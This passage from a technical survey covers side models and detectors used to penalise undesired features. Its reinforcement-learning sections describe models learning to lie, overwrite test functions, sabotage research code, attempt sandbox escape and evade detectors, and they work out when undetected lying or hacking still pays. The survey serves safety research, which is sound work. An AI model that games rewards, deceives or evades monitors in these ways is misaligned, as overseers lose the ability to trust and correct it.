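where ŷ is the classifier's score, s is group membership and Corr is their correlation over the acceptable content in each batch. This needs no side model, so there is no second network to keep in balance with the first. The ratio was 1.05, almost the same as with the adversary, and training was more stable. With a second penalty of the same kind for another group, that group's ratio fell to 1.11, although its false positive rate did not improve.

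The correlation penalty compares only the groups' average scores, so it does not guarantee equal error rates, and Beutel and colleagues do not claim that it does. If half of one group's acceptable content scored 0.2 and half scored 0.8, while all of another group's scored 0.5, the correlation would be zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rates would be 50% and 0%. An adversary that could represent a curved relationship between score and group would detect this difference, but Beutel and colleagues judged that a stable penalty mattered more in a working product.

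## Side models that flag the feature in reinforcement learning

An undesired behaviour such as lying is often visible only in a language model's finished text. In that case, developers can use a detector to flag outputs that show the behaviour and give them a lower reward.

### How a penalty on the reward changes the policy

Write D(y) for the detector's verdict on an output y, which is 1 if it flags the output and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the penalised reward

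r(y) = R(y) − λ · D(y),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ the penalty weight. Some detectors give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and the penalty then grows with the score.

Training tries to raise the average of r over the policy's outputs. If π(y) is the probability of output y, that average is Σ_y π(y) r(y). When r depends only on the text, its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

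Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. This is called a *policy gradient*. The policy writes some answers, the detector scores them, and a training step makes each answer more or less probable according to its reward. The formula uses the detector's score but not its derivative, so the detector can be a probe, another company's language model or even a person.

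Most of the studies below use a version of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO usually also divides the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, but the examples below leave out this step.

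If the detector is a probe on the current policy's activations, its score for the same text can change as the policy trains. The exact gradient of the expected reward then has a second term, the average of ∇r(y), which policy-gradient training leaves out. The direct loss penalty in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* adds a term of this kind. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, its score depends only on the text, so the second term is zero.

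### When lying stops paying on average

In the main experiment by Cundy and Gleave, a truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the detector misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. The undetected lie earns most because they assume that ordinary labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it. If the detector catches a share t of lies (its true positive rate), the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

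This is less than 1, the reward for the truth, once t exceeds one third.

| True positive rate | Average reward for a lie | Reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 33% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 1 |

More generally, if the reward is u for an undetected lie, h for the truth and d for a detected lie, lying stops earning more than the truth on average once the true positive rate reaches (u − h)/(u − d). A harsher penalty lowers this threshold. With d = −4, for example, it would be one sixth.

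However, an undetected lie still gets a higher reward than any truthful answer. Suppose the policy answers a prompt four times, with one undetected lie, two truthful answers and one detected lie. The average reward is 0.75, so the advantages are +1.25 for the undetected lie, +0.25 for each truthful answer and −1.75 for the detected lie. Training discourages the detected lie, but it encourages the undetected lie five times as strongly as either truthful answer.

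The threshold of one third would be a good guide if the detector missed lies at random. If it mostly misses lies of a particular kind, a policy that tells only those lies earns a reward close to 2 every time, no matter how many other lies the detector would have caught.

### What decided whether training produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations to find out what happens in practice. Each prompt gives the model several facts, and a user asks about one of them. In one example, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts in the prompt.

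Cundy and Gleave trained the detector, a logistic regression on activations from the language model's middle layer, on 5% of the conversations and used it only to label the rest. For each pair of answers, a simulated labeller chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and the rewards above. It chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%, although the paper reports about 5%. Cundy and Gleave then trained a reward model on these choices and used GRPO to train the policy, usually an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the reward model's scores.

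This arrangement is meant to save money. Cheap labellers handle most answers, and expensive ones, who can recognise lies, check only the answers the detector flags. A false alarm therefore leads to an extra check but doesn't lower the reward for a truthful answer.

The detector's true positive rate was one of three things that decided whether the trained policy was honest. When it was below roughly 70% to 75%, policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers, even at true positive rates about twice the one-third threshold. At 95%, the policy lied in 8% of its answers. Developers can raise the true positive rate by accepting more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%.

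The amount of exploration also mattered. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the policy doesn't try out answers of its own. With the same labels, policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave explain that GRPO compares many answers to the same prompt, so the policy can learn which lies score well, while DPO has only one pair per prompt.

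The third factor was the KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. With a true positive rate of about 70%, lying almost disappeared when the penalty's weight β was high, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. With a true positive rate of about 90%, β made much less difference.

The effect of β can be so abrupt because β appears in an exponent. The policy that maximises R − β · D_KL gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 99% of the time and otherwise tells lies that the detector misses. If the reward for these lies is 1 higher than for the truth, optimisation multiplies the odds of lying by e^(1/β).

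| β | Factor on the odds of lying | Share of lies in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The KL penalty protects honesty here only because the reference model is honest. Training may also stop well short of the best policy, and the reward model only approximates the rewards in the example. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that predicted the assigned rewards more directly, the policy generally lied more at the same true positive rate. A better reward model can increase lying because it is better at identifying the lies that the detector misses.

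Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, and a strong KL penalty towards an honest model. The 90% figure may not hold in other settings, because they used only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a single dataset, which had no measure of how useful an answer was. Model size had no clear effect within that range.

### A penalty for overwriting the tests

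*Steering RL Training*, published by Wong, Engels and Nanda in December 2025, tested detectors on reward hacking, which is easier to verify than lying. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and a loophole let the model overwrite it. The reward was 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. An answer counted as reward hacking if it passed only the model's own version of the tests.

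Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked on 79% of the test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

They then compared two ways of using a detector. The *penalty* subtracted 3, the reward for a correct solution, from the reward of every flagged answer. *Screening* removed flagged answers from the training step, so they had no effect on the policy. They ran each combination three times, with different random seeds.

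| Detector | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 80% (penalty runs) | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run of three |
| Language model as judge | About 50% | Hacking stayed at or below 20% in every run | Hacking took over in two runs of three |

*Steering RL Training* also degraded the true labels by flipping 10% of them at random. A penalty based on these 90% accurate labels left an average of 15% hacking, while one based on the 80% accurate probe left none. The paper suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. Accuracy also counts missed hacks and false alarms equally, so the probe could have caught nearly every hack if most of its errors were false alarms. But the whole difference came from one run in three, so it may also be chance.

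The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks, which was enough for the penalty to keep hacking down. Its many false alarms considerably lowered the model's coding performance, whether they led to penalties or to screening.

With the true labels, both the penalty and screening led to better coding than training in an environment without the loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda were surprised by this and could not explain it. Across all the runs, coding tended to be better when the detector was more accurate. At the same detector accuracy, performance was an average of 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with the penalty. A penalty applies to a whole answer, so a false alarm discourages all the good code in it, whereas a false alarm in screening only wastes the example.

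### Penalty against screening

A hypothetical group of 16 answers shows why the penalty suppressed hacking better. Ten are honest failures, which earn 0.5 each for formatting, and two are honest solutions, which earn 3.5 each. The other four are hacks, which also earn 3.5 each unless the detector flags them. The detector flags three of the hacks and none of the honest answers.

| Countermeasure | Advantage of each flagged hack | Advantage of the missed hack | Total for the four hacks |
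|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.88 | +1.88 | +7.50 |
| Screening | None | +2.31 | +2.31 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.56 | +2.44 | +0.75 |
| Penalty of 6 | −3.00 | +3.00 | −6.00 |

Screening removes most of the reward for hacking but does not penalise it. Any hack that screening misses also has more influence on the training step, because fewer answers remain. In one screening run, the probe removed more than half of the answers, but the few remaining hacks were enough for hacking to become dominant.

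A penalty of 3 does better, but hacking still gains on balance in this example, as it did in one run with the degraded labels. The detector flagged 90% of the hacks, leaving them with a reward of 0.5, and missed the other 10%, which earned 3.5. The average hack therefore earned 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With a penalty of 4, the average would have been −0.1.

Even screening with the true labels did not fully stop hacking. The labels covered only successful hacks, so answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function stayed in the training data. Replacing the test function became more common, and some hacking grew with it. *hacktrace* argues for training detectors on attempts for a similar reason. If a model deletes a failing test and another test still fails, a detector trained only on successful cheating learns to treat the attempt as acceptable. On problems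 where the model could edit the tests, such detectors often rated attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work.

### How large the penalty has to be

The rewards in these coding experiments give a more general condition. Suppose the detector catches a share t of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, and the policy solves a share p of the problems when it tries honestly. The average hack earns 3.5 − λt, and the average honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − λf. Honesty pays better if

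λ(t − f) > 3(1 − p).

Harder problems require a larger penalty, because honest attempts succeed less often. False alarms also raise the requirement, because they make honesty less rewarding.

The condition helps explain why a later study by the same researchers found much weaker protection. Wong and colleagues used the same model and loophole, but trained for 400 steps instead of 200 and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Their detectors were a probe trained on deception examples from unrelated datasets and a larger language model acting as a judge. With a simple penalty from either detector, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

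The next table applies the condition to detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, assuming that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The standard penalty was 3.

| Detector | Hacks caught | False alarms | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deception probe, strict threshold | 13% | 1% | 19.7 |
| General deception probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 5.8 |
| General deception probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 40% | 5.0 |
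| True labels with 10% flipped | 90% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Probe trained on this kind of hacking | 92% | About 5% | 2.8 |

With the general probe, hacking received more reward than honest behaviour from the start. The probe trained on examples of test overwriting met the condition and suppressed hacking. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was also trained on examples of hacks in this environment, so its 0% result is consistent with the later failures.

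The condition describes only the incentive, and a policy may not discover the hack within a given number of steps. The detection rates can also change as the policy trains. Wong and colleagues tried four language models as judges. All four had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones remained more accurate during it. Coding performance at the end of training was 19.4% with the most capable judge and 12.7% with the standard one.

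Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a detector, all runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. A model that often solves problems honestly gets more reward that way, so it has less to gain from hacking.

A larger penalty suppressed hacking more effectively, but when it was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of the runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. Because policies can learn to evade detectors, especially when the penalty dominates the reward, Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe. Screening brought no benefit with judges, and some runs with probes still ended in hacking.

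They tested their advice in two other environments. In one, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis. The reward gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so the model learned to agree. A simple probe penalty did not reduce this. With a lower detection threshold, easier questions and screening, the rate of wrong agreement was 22.4 percentage points lower than in training without a detector, and accuracy was 1.2 points lower. With a better judge instead of the probe, the rate fell by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

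In the other environment, the model wrote short biographies. The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. An improved judge penalty lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 points, but the best version with a probe lowered it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

*hacktrace* gives the clearest evidence about the size of the penalty, because it varied λ over a wide range. The study trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. Its detector read the activations the model produced while writing code. This added about 0.1 seconds to a 107-second training step. In the results below, some of the training problems had faulty tests that only a cheating solution could pass.

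| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The penalty had almost no effect at λ = 0.5, where a detected cheat still ranked above an honest failure. At λ = 10, cheating nearly disappeared and honest successes more than tripled. A version for a 14-billion-parameter model worked about as well, reducing the share of passing solutions that cheated from 95.9% to 4.0%.

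These conditions were unusually favourable. The detector was very accurate and had been trained on the same kind of cheating, and most of the runs lasted only 120 steps. The prompts also permitted cheating, because they told the model that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Before this training, only 0.9% of the model's attempts under a neutral prompt involved shortcuts. The results therefore show that a penalty can suppress a behaviour that the prompt invites, but they don't show how often the penalty would be needed in ordinary use.

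### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used detectors against hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking such claims usually requires a web search, which is too expensive to repeat for every answer during training, so they trained probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, with web search.

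The method has three steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer by the policy, Gemma-3-12B, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The policy receives each suspect claim in a separate prompt and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. Training multiplies this score by ratings of how readable and relevant the text is, and uses the product as the reward.

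The policy therefore earns reward for correcting a false claim but doesn't lose reward for making it. This differs from the penalties above, although here too the detector affects the policy through a number attached to each output.

The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the policy's text. Using a frozen copy matters mainly because the policy can then change its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the work, says that running the probes on this copy also prevents the gradient from flowing through them, but an ordinary policy gradient would not flow through them anyway. The probes gave similar results on the trained policy's own activations, though whether a detector stays valid after training is a separate question.

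With the probes running and the best of 32 possible repairs chosen for each suspect claim, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure has three parts:

- The trained policy made 10% fewer false claims by itself, without any help from the probes.
- Inserting the repairs into the answer as the policy wrote it accounted for 35 percentage points, because the policy made fewer mistakes in the text that followed.
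- The repairs themselves accounted for the remaining 13 points.

Only the 10% measures how far training changed the policy's ordinary behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the model already achieved a reduction of about 31% when the probes flagged its claims and its repairs went into the text. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from running the probes while the model is in use, and developers would lose that part if they discarded the side models after training.

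The 10% does seem to be a real improvement in accuracy, because the policy made about as many claims per answer (63.4 on average) as the original model (63.6). Results on ten standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, with the largest drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on a test of general knowledge. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data for the probes and also graded the final answers, so any systematic errors it made could have affected both.

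The main practical advantage of probes was cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps of the run.

### Accounts from AI companies

Anthropic and Redwood Research tested a hacking penalty on a large model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

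One run penalised cheating using true labels instead of a fallible detector. According to *Steering RL Training*, the penalty was effective at keeping the misbehaviour from spreading beyond the coding tasks. The paper's abstract, as quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, also lists preventing reward hacking as one of three effective countermeasures, alongside more varied safety training and a change to the training prompts. thezvi adds that removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help. The run supports penalising reward hacking, but because the labels were correct, it provides little evidence about how accurate a detector has to be.

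Anthropic's more recent *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) puts more emphasis on fixing the training environments. It reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April, the company stopped changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and put them back only after repairs.

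Anthropic also describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment. During evaluations, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic does not explain the modification, say whether a flagged output loses reward, or give figures for the classifier's effect on training.

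Companies also restrict which parts of an output can affect the reward. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded this reasoning in some reinforcement learning runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to keep chains of thought out of the reward because it expects that enough training pressure on them would make them less informative. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the reasoning, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

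## What it takes to know an undesired feature in advance

For every side model described so far, developers had to know in advance which feature they did not want. This knowledge comes in several forms, some much harder to get than others.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

A name or description of the feature takes the least work to provide. It is enough if a program can find the feature or a language model can judge whether it is present. For example, a program can use a list of negation words to label every sentence pair automatically. Otherwise, people have to label all or a sample of the training set. Developers may also know of a restricted input or a restricted model that captures the feature and little else.

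| Prior knowledge | Example | Form of the method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A name or description | "The answer replaces the test function" | Detector, when a language model is the judge |
| Labels on every training example | Each person's sex in the census data | Adversary |
| Labels on a few examples | Truthful and deceptive answers for 5% of the conversations | Detector, when it is a probe |
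| A restricted input or model | The first token of the hypothesis | Bias-only model |

These requirements can be relaxed. An adversary can train on partly labelled data, as Google's did, but the penalty then applies only to the labelled examples. A bias-only model needs no labels for the feature because it learns from the ordinary task labels, but developers must still know which part of the input contains the feature.

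Developers need to know the undesired feature even if they wait until the model is in use to correct for it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites each text so that the undesired feature takes another value, for example by changing the names and pronouns in a biography. This method assumes that developers know the feature and all its possible values.

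### Training with auxiliary labels

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, worked out what developers can do when every training example has a label for the undesired feature. They call this an auxiliary label, and the finished model does not need it. They assume that the task label Y and the feature V are correlated and both affect the input, but neither causes the other, as with a bird's species and the background of its photograph.

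The method has two parts. The first gives each training example the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v),

which makes the label and the feature independent in the weighted data. In the negation example, half the pairs are contradictions and half contain a negation word. Pairs that follow the negation rule therefore get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and the exceptions get 0.25/0.05, or 5. The groups of 450 and 50 pairs all count as 250, the same as in the shifted test set. (The assumption about causes fails for negation words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

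The second part penalises a statistical distance between the main model's representations of examples with the feature and of examples without it. Makar and colleagues compute this distance directly, as Veitch and colleagues did. Without the weights, the penalty would push the model towards demographic parity and make it less accurate. The penalty is needed too, because if only the weights were used, a few heavily weighted exceptions would have so much influence that the result would depend on which exceptions the sample contained.

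They tested the method on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the undesired feature. They chose the training images so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had it. Each score below is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

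| Training method | Shifted test set | Test set like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Penalty within each label, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The averages are over only five runs, but the full method beats weights alone on the shifted test set by about three standard errors. Makar and colleagues concede that developers have to know about the undesired feature beforehand. Developers who only suspect one can use tools that highlight which parts of an image affected the output, but they still need knowledge of the subject to decide whether the model should use those parts.

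### Why the training data cannot identify the feature

Suppose every contradictory sentence pair in the training set contained a negation word and no other pair did. A classifier that looked for negation words and one that judged by meaning would fit the labels equally well. The data would not show which classifier the developers wanted, and more data of the same kind would not help.

The difficulty remains when one feature predicts the label better than the other. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. X₁ matches the label in 75% of the data and X₂ in 85%. The data come from two sources of equal size, but the learner does not know which source each example came from. Two different processes could have produced these data.

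| Process | Core feature | Undesired feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ determines the label, with 75% reliability in both sources | X₂ copies the label, with 80% reliability in one source and 90% in the other |
| Second | X₂ determines the label, with 85% reliability in both sources | X₁ copies the label, with 80% reliability in one source and 70% in the other |

In both cases, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learner given only inputs and labels therefore cannot tell the two processes apart, even though it should avoid a different feature in each. If it were also given the source of each example, it could look for the feature whose reliability stays the same across sources.

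Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each example came from. They define core features as the direct causes of the label. If the data also contain undesired features, another data-generating process can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but its core features include at least part of what was undesired in the original process.

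Despite the theorem, a method that adds an assumption can succeed wherever the assumption is true. The term "undesired feature" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than it does for developers, who may reject a feature that does affect the label, such as a person's sex in predicting absence from work. In that case, developers could know all the causes and still have to decide which features to penalise.

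Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with coloured handwritten digits. In the usual version, the digit's shape determines the label and its colour tends to match the label. They built a second version in which colour determines the label and shape tends to match it. In the test data, the undesired feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
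|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the source of each example | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary, with only the core feature in the input | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Learning from Failure and EIIL are meant to work without knowledge of the undesired feature. EIIL uses an ordinarily trained model to split the data into two artificial environments, then looks for features that predict the label equally well in both. It did well when colour was the undesired feature and far worse than guessing when colour was the core feature. Learning from Failure had the opposite problem. Only IRM, which was given the true sources of the data, did well in both cases.

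Knowing the sources is still outside knowledge, though it is weaker than being able to name the feature. Lin and colleagues show that a related variable, such as when or where a photograph was taken, can also be enough for their method if it meets two conditions, both of which they prove are necessary. First, the variable must give no further information about the label once the core features are known. Second, for every undesired feature, there must be a way to split the data by this variable so that the feature's relationship with the label differs between the parts. A split computed from the inputs and labels, like EIIL's, can violate the first condition.

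In one test, a network had to judge from photographs whether people were smiling, and gender was the undesired feature. Lin and colleagues gave their method no gender labels, only other annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven annotations, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. Developers who choose such annotations don't have to name the undesired feature, but they need to know enough about causes to judge whether the first condition holds.

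### Assumptions that take the place of knowledge

Many methods are nevertheless presented as needing no knowledge of the bias. They usually train a side model that is supposed to pick up the undesired feature, then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. *Echoes* (2023), which presents one such method, states their shared assumption that biased features are easier to learn than the intended ones, so a network learns them earlier.

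Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) introduced an influential version in *Learning from Failure*. They train two networks at the same time, one deliberately biased and the other learning more from examples that are relatively hard for the biased one. This relies on their observation that networks use a spurious correlation only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and mostly early in training. The method therefore still needs human knowledge, but of a kind they describe as more generic and easier to obtain.

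A simpler method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains the side model for only a few passes through the data and then gives its mistakes extra weight in training the main model. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, try to make those mistakes more informative. Their method, BAM, gives every training example i its own adjustable vector b_i and minimises the average of

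loss(f(x_i) + c · b_i, y_i),

where f(x_i) is the network's output and c is a constant. Training can fit a difficult example by changing b_i alone, so the network itself learns less from it and more from the easy examples. Li, Liu and Hu then remove the vectors, find the training examples that the network gets wrong and continue training the same network with more weight on them. The side model is thus an early stage of the main model.

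Most methods of this type still need labels for the undesired feature on a small validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. According to Li, Liu and Hu, earlier studies found that choosing by average accuracy instead lowered accuracy in the worst group by 10% to 25%. They propose stopping when accuracy is most similar across classes, which requires only task labels. This worked well on all the datasets they tried, but similar class accuracies do not guarantee similar group accuracies. In the negation example, a classifier that follows the negation rule gets exactly 90% of the contradictions and 90% of the other training pairs right, so its class accuracies are equal even though it gets every exception wrong.

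Other methods restrict the side model's size instead of its training time. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) places a small network in front of an image classifier and trains it to change the image so that the classifier does worse. It assumes that a network this small can remove only simple features, and that these are the undesired ones. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks for the undesired feature in how the training examples cluster, and assumes that a model becomes biased only when the undesired feature is stronger than the core feature.

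There are conditions under which assumptions like these hold. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified network that the undesired feature is learned faster at first if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the undesired and the core feature. If α is the share of examples on which the undesired feature agrees with the label, then at 90% agreement it has to be at least 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. But developers who don't know what the undesired feature is can't measure its strength.

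The coloured digits are one case in which the assumption is false. When colour determines the label, the feature that a network learns most readily is the one it should use, and a method that avoids this feature ends up relying on shape. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a less obvious case, in which the network learns both features at the same time. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A feature of degree d is the sign of

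x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d,

computed on its own part of the string. They call this a staircase function because networks learn it one term at a time, starting with the simplest.

In one experiment, the undesired feature had degree 7 and the core feature degree 14, and the two agreed in 90% of examples. The undesired feature was simpler overall, but the first steps of both features were equally easy, so a side model stopped early had learned some of each. Its mistakes could no longer be used to identify the examples on which the undesired feature fails, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods based on early learning can fail completely. They argue that staircase functions, which a network learns in steps, resemble real data better than features it learns all at once.

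A dataset with two undesired features creates a further problem. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of pictures for training a network to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

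Which feature JTT suppressed therefore depended on how long the side model was trained. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when only one of the two features was misleading.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT, side model trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT, side model trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 |

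With one extra pass, the method increased the harm from misleading backgrounds instead of reducing it. A developer who didn't know about both features would have had no reason to prefer either setting.

### Language models that propose candidate features

Instead of assuming that undesired features are easy, developers can ask a language model which features should not matter. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *MAVias*, do this for pictures in three steps:

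1. An image-tagging model lists what each training picture shows. For a picture of a dog, the tags might include "dog", "couch", "pillow" and "red".
2. A language model decides which tags are irrelevant to the class. Its instructions treat physical parts and defining characteristics as relevant, and backgrounds, lighting and other objects as irrelevant.
3. Another model turns the irrelevant tags into a vector, and a small side model converts the vector into logits. Training adds these to the main model's logits.

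Adding the main model's logits to those of a bias-only model, which receives the irrelevant tags, amounts to a product of experts. An extra term in the loss keeps either model from dominating the other.

On UrbanCars, MAVias's accuracy fell by 4.1 points with a misleading background, 2.4 with a misleading object and 6.7 with both. These drops are close to the 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points for Li, Evtimov and colleagues' method, which edits pictures and requires developers to know both kinds of feature. But on pictures like those in training, MAVias was 92.8% accurate, compared with 96.7% for that method and 97.6% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, Sarridis and colleagues report that MAVias was 93.7% accurate in the worst group, compared with 86.7% for JTT.

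The outside knowledge now comes from the language model and its instructions. This works for clearly irrelevant features, such as a couch beside a dog, but only if the tagging model can name them. It doesn't work for a feature like negation, which the main model should use but not rely on alone, because tags are sorted only into relevant and irrelevant.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) looks for undesired features by examining the classifier's mistakes. A vision-language model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, as well as those it confidently gets right. A language model turns the differences between these descriptions into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The method then edits the suspected feature in some pictures and checks whether the classifier's output changes more than it does after a comparable but irrelevant edit. If so, it retrains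 the classifier on edited pictures, without a penalty from a second model.

An earlier check against simple changes, such as flipping or cropping the picture, wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits. Checking against comparable edits instead reduced that number to zero, though Alavi introduced this check only after seeing the earlier one fail.

The method identified the main undesired features in most of the picture datasets, but removing them was harder. The table gives the lowest accuracy in any group of pictures. For CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair without relying on gender.

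| Dataset | Ordinary training | With the benchmark's own edits | With generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

With the benchmark's own edits, the language model only had to pick from a short list that already contained the right answer. Generated edits often left the proposed feature in place, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. On sentence pairs, the search found only stylistic features, and training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting worked slightly better than choosing among them.

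Edits that damage the core feature are more harmful than edits that do nothing. In another experiment, Alavi suppressed one of two undesired features and spoiled 5% of the edits by replacing the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Developers who use automatically proposed edits therefore need to check a sample by hand, which requires some of the knowledge the automation was supposed to replace.

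### Incomplete lists

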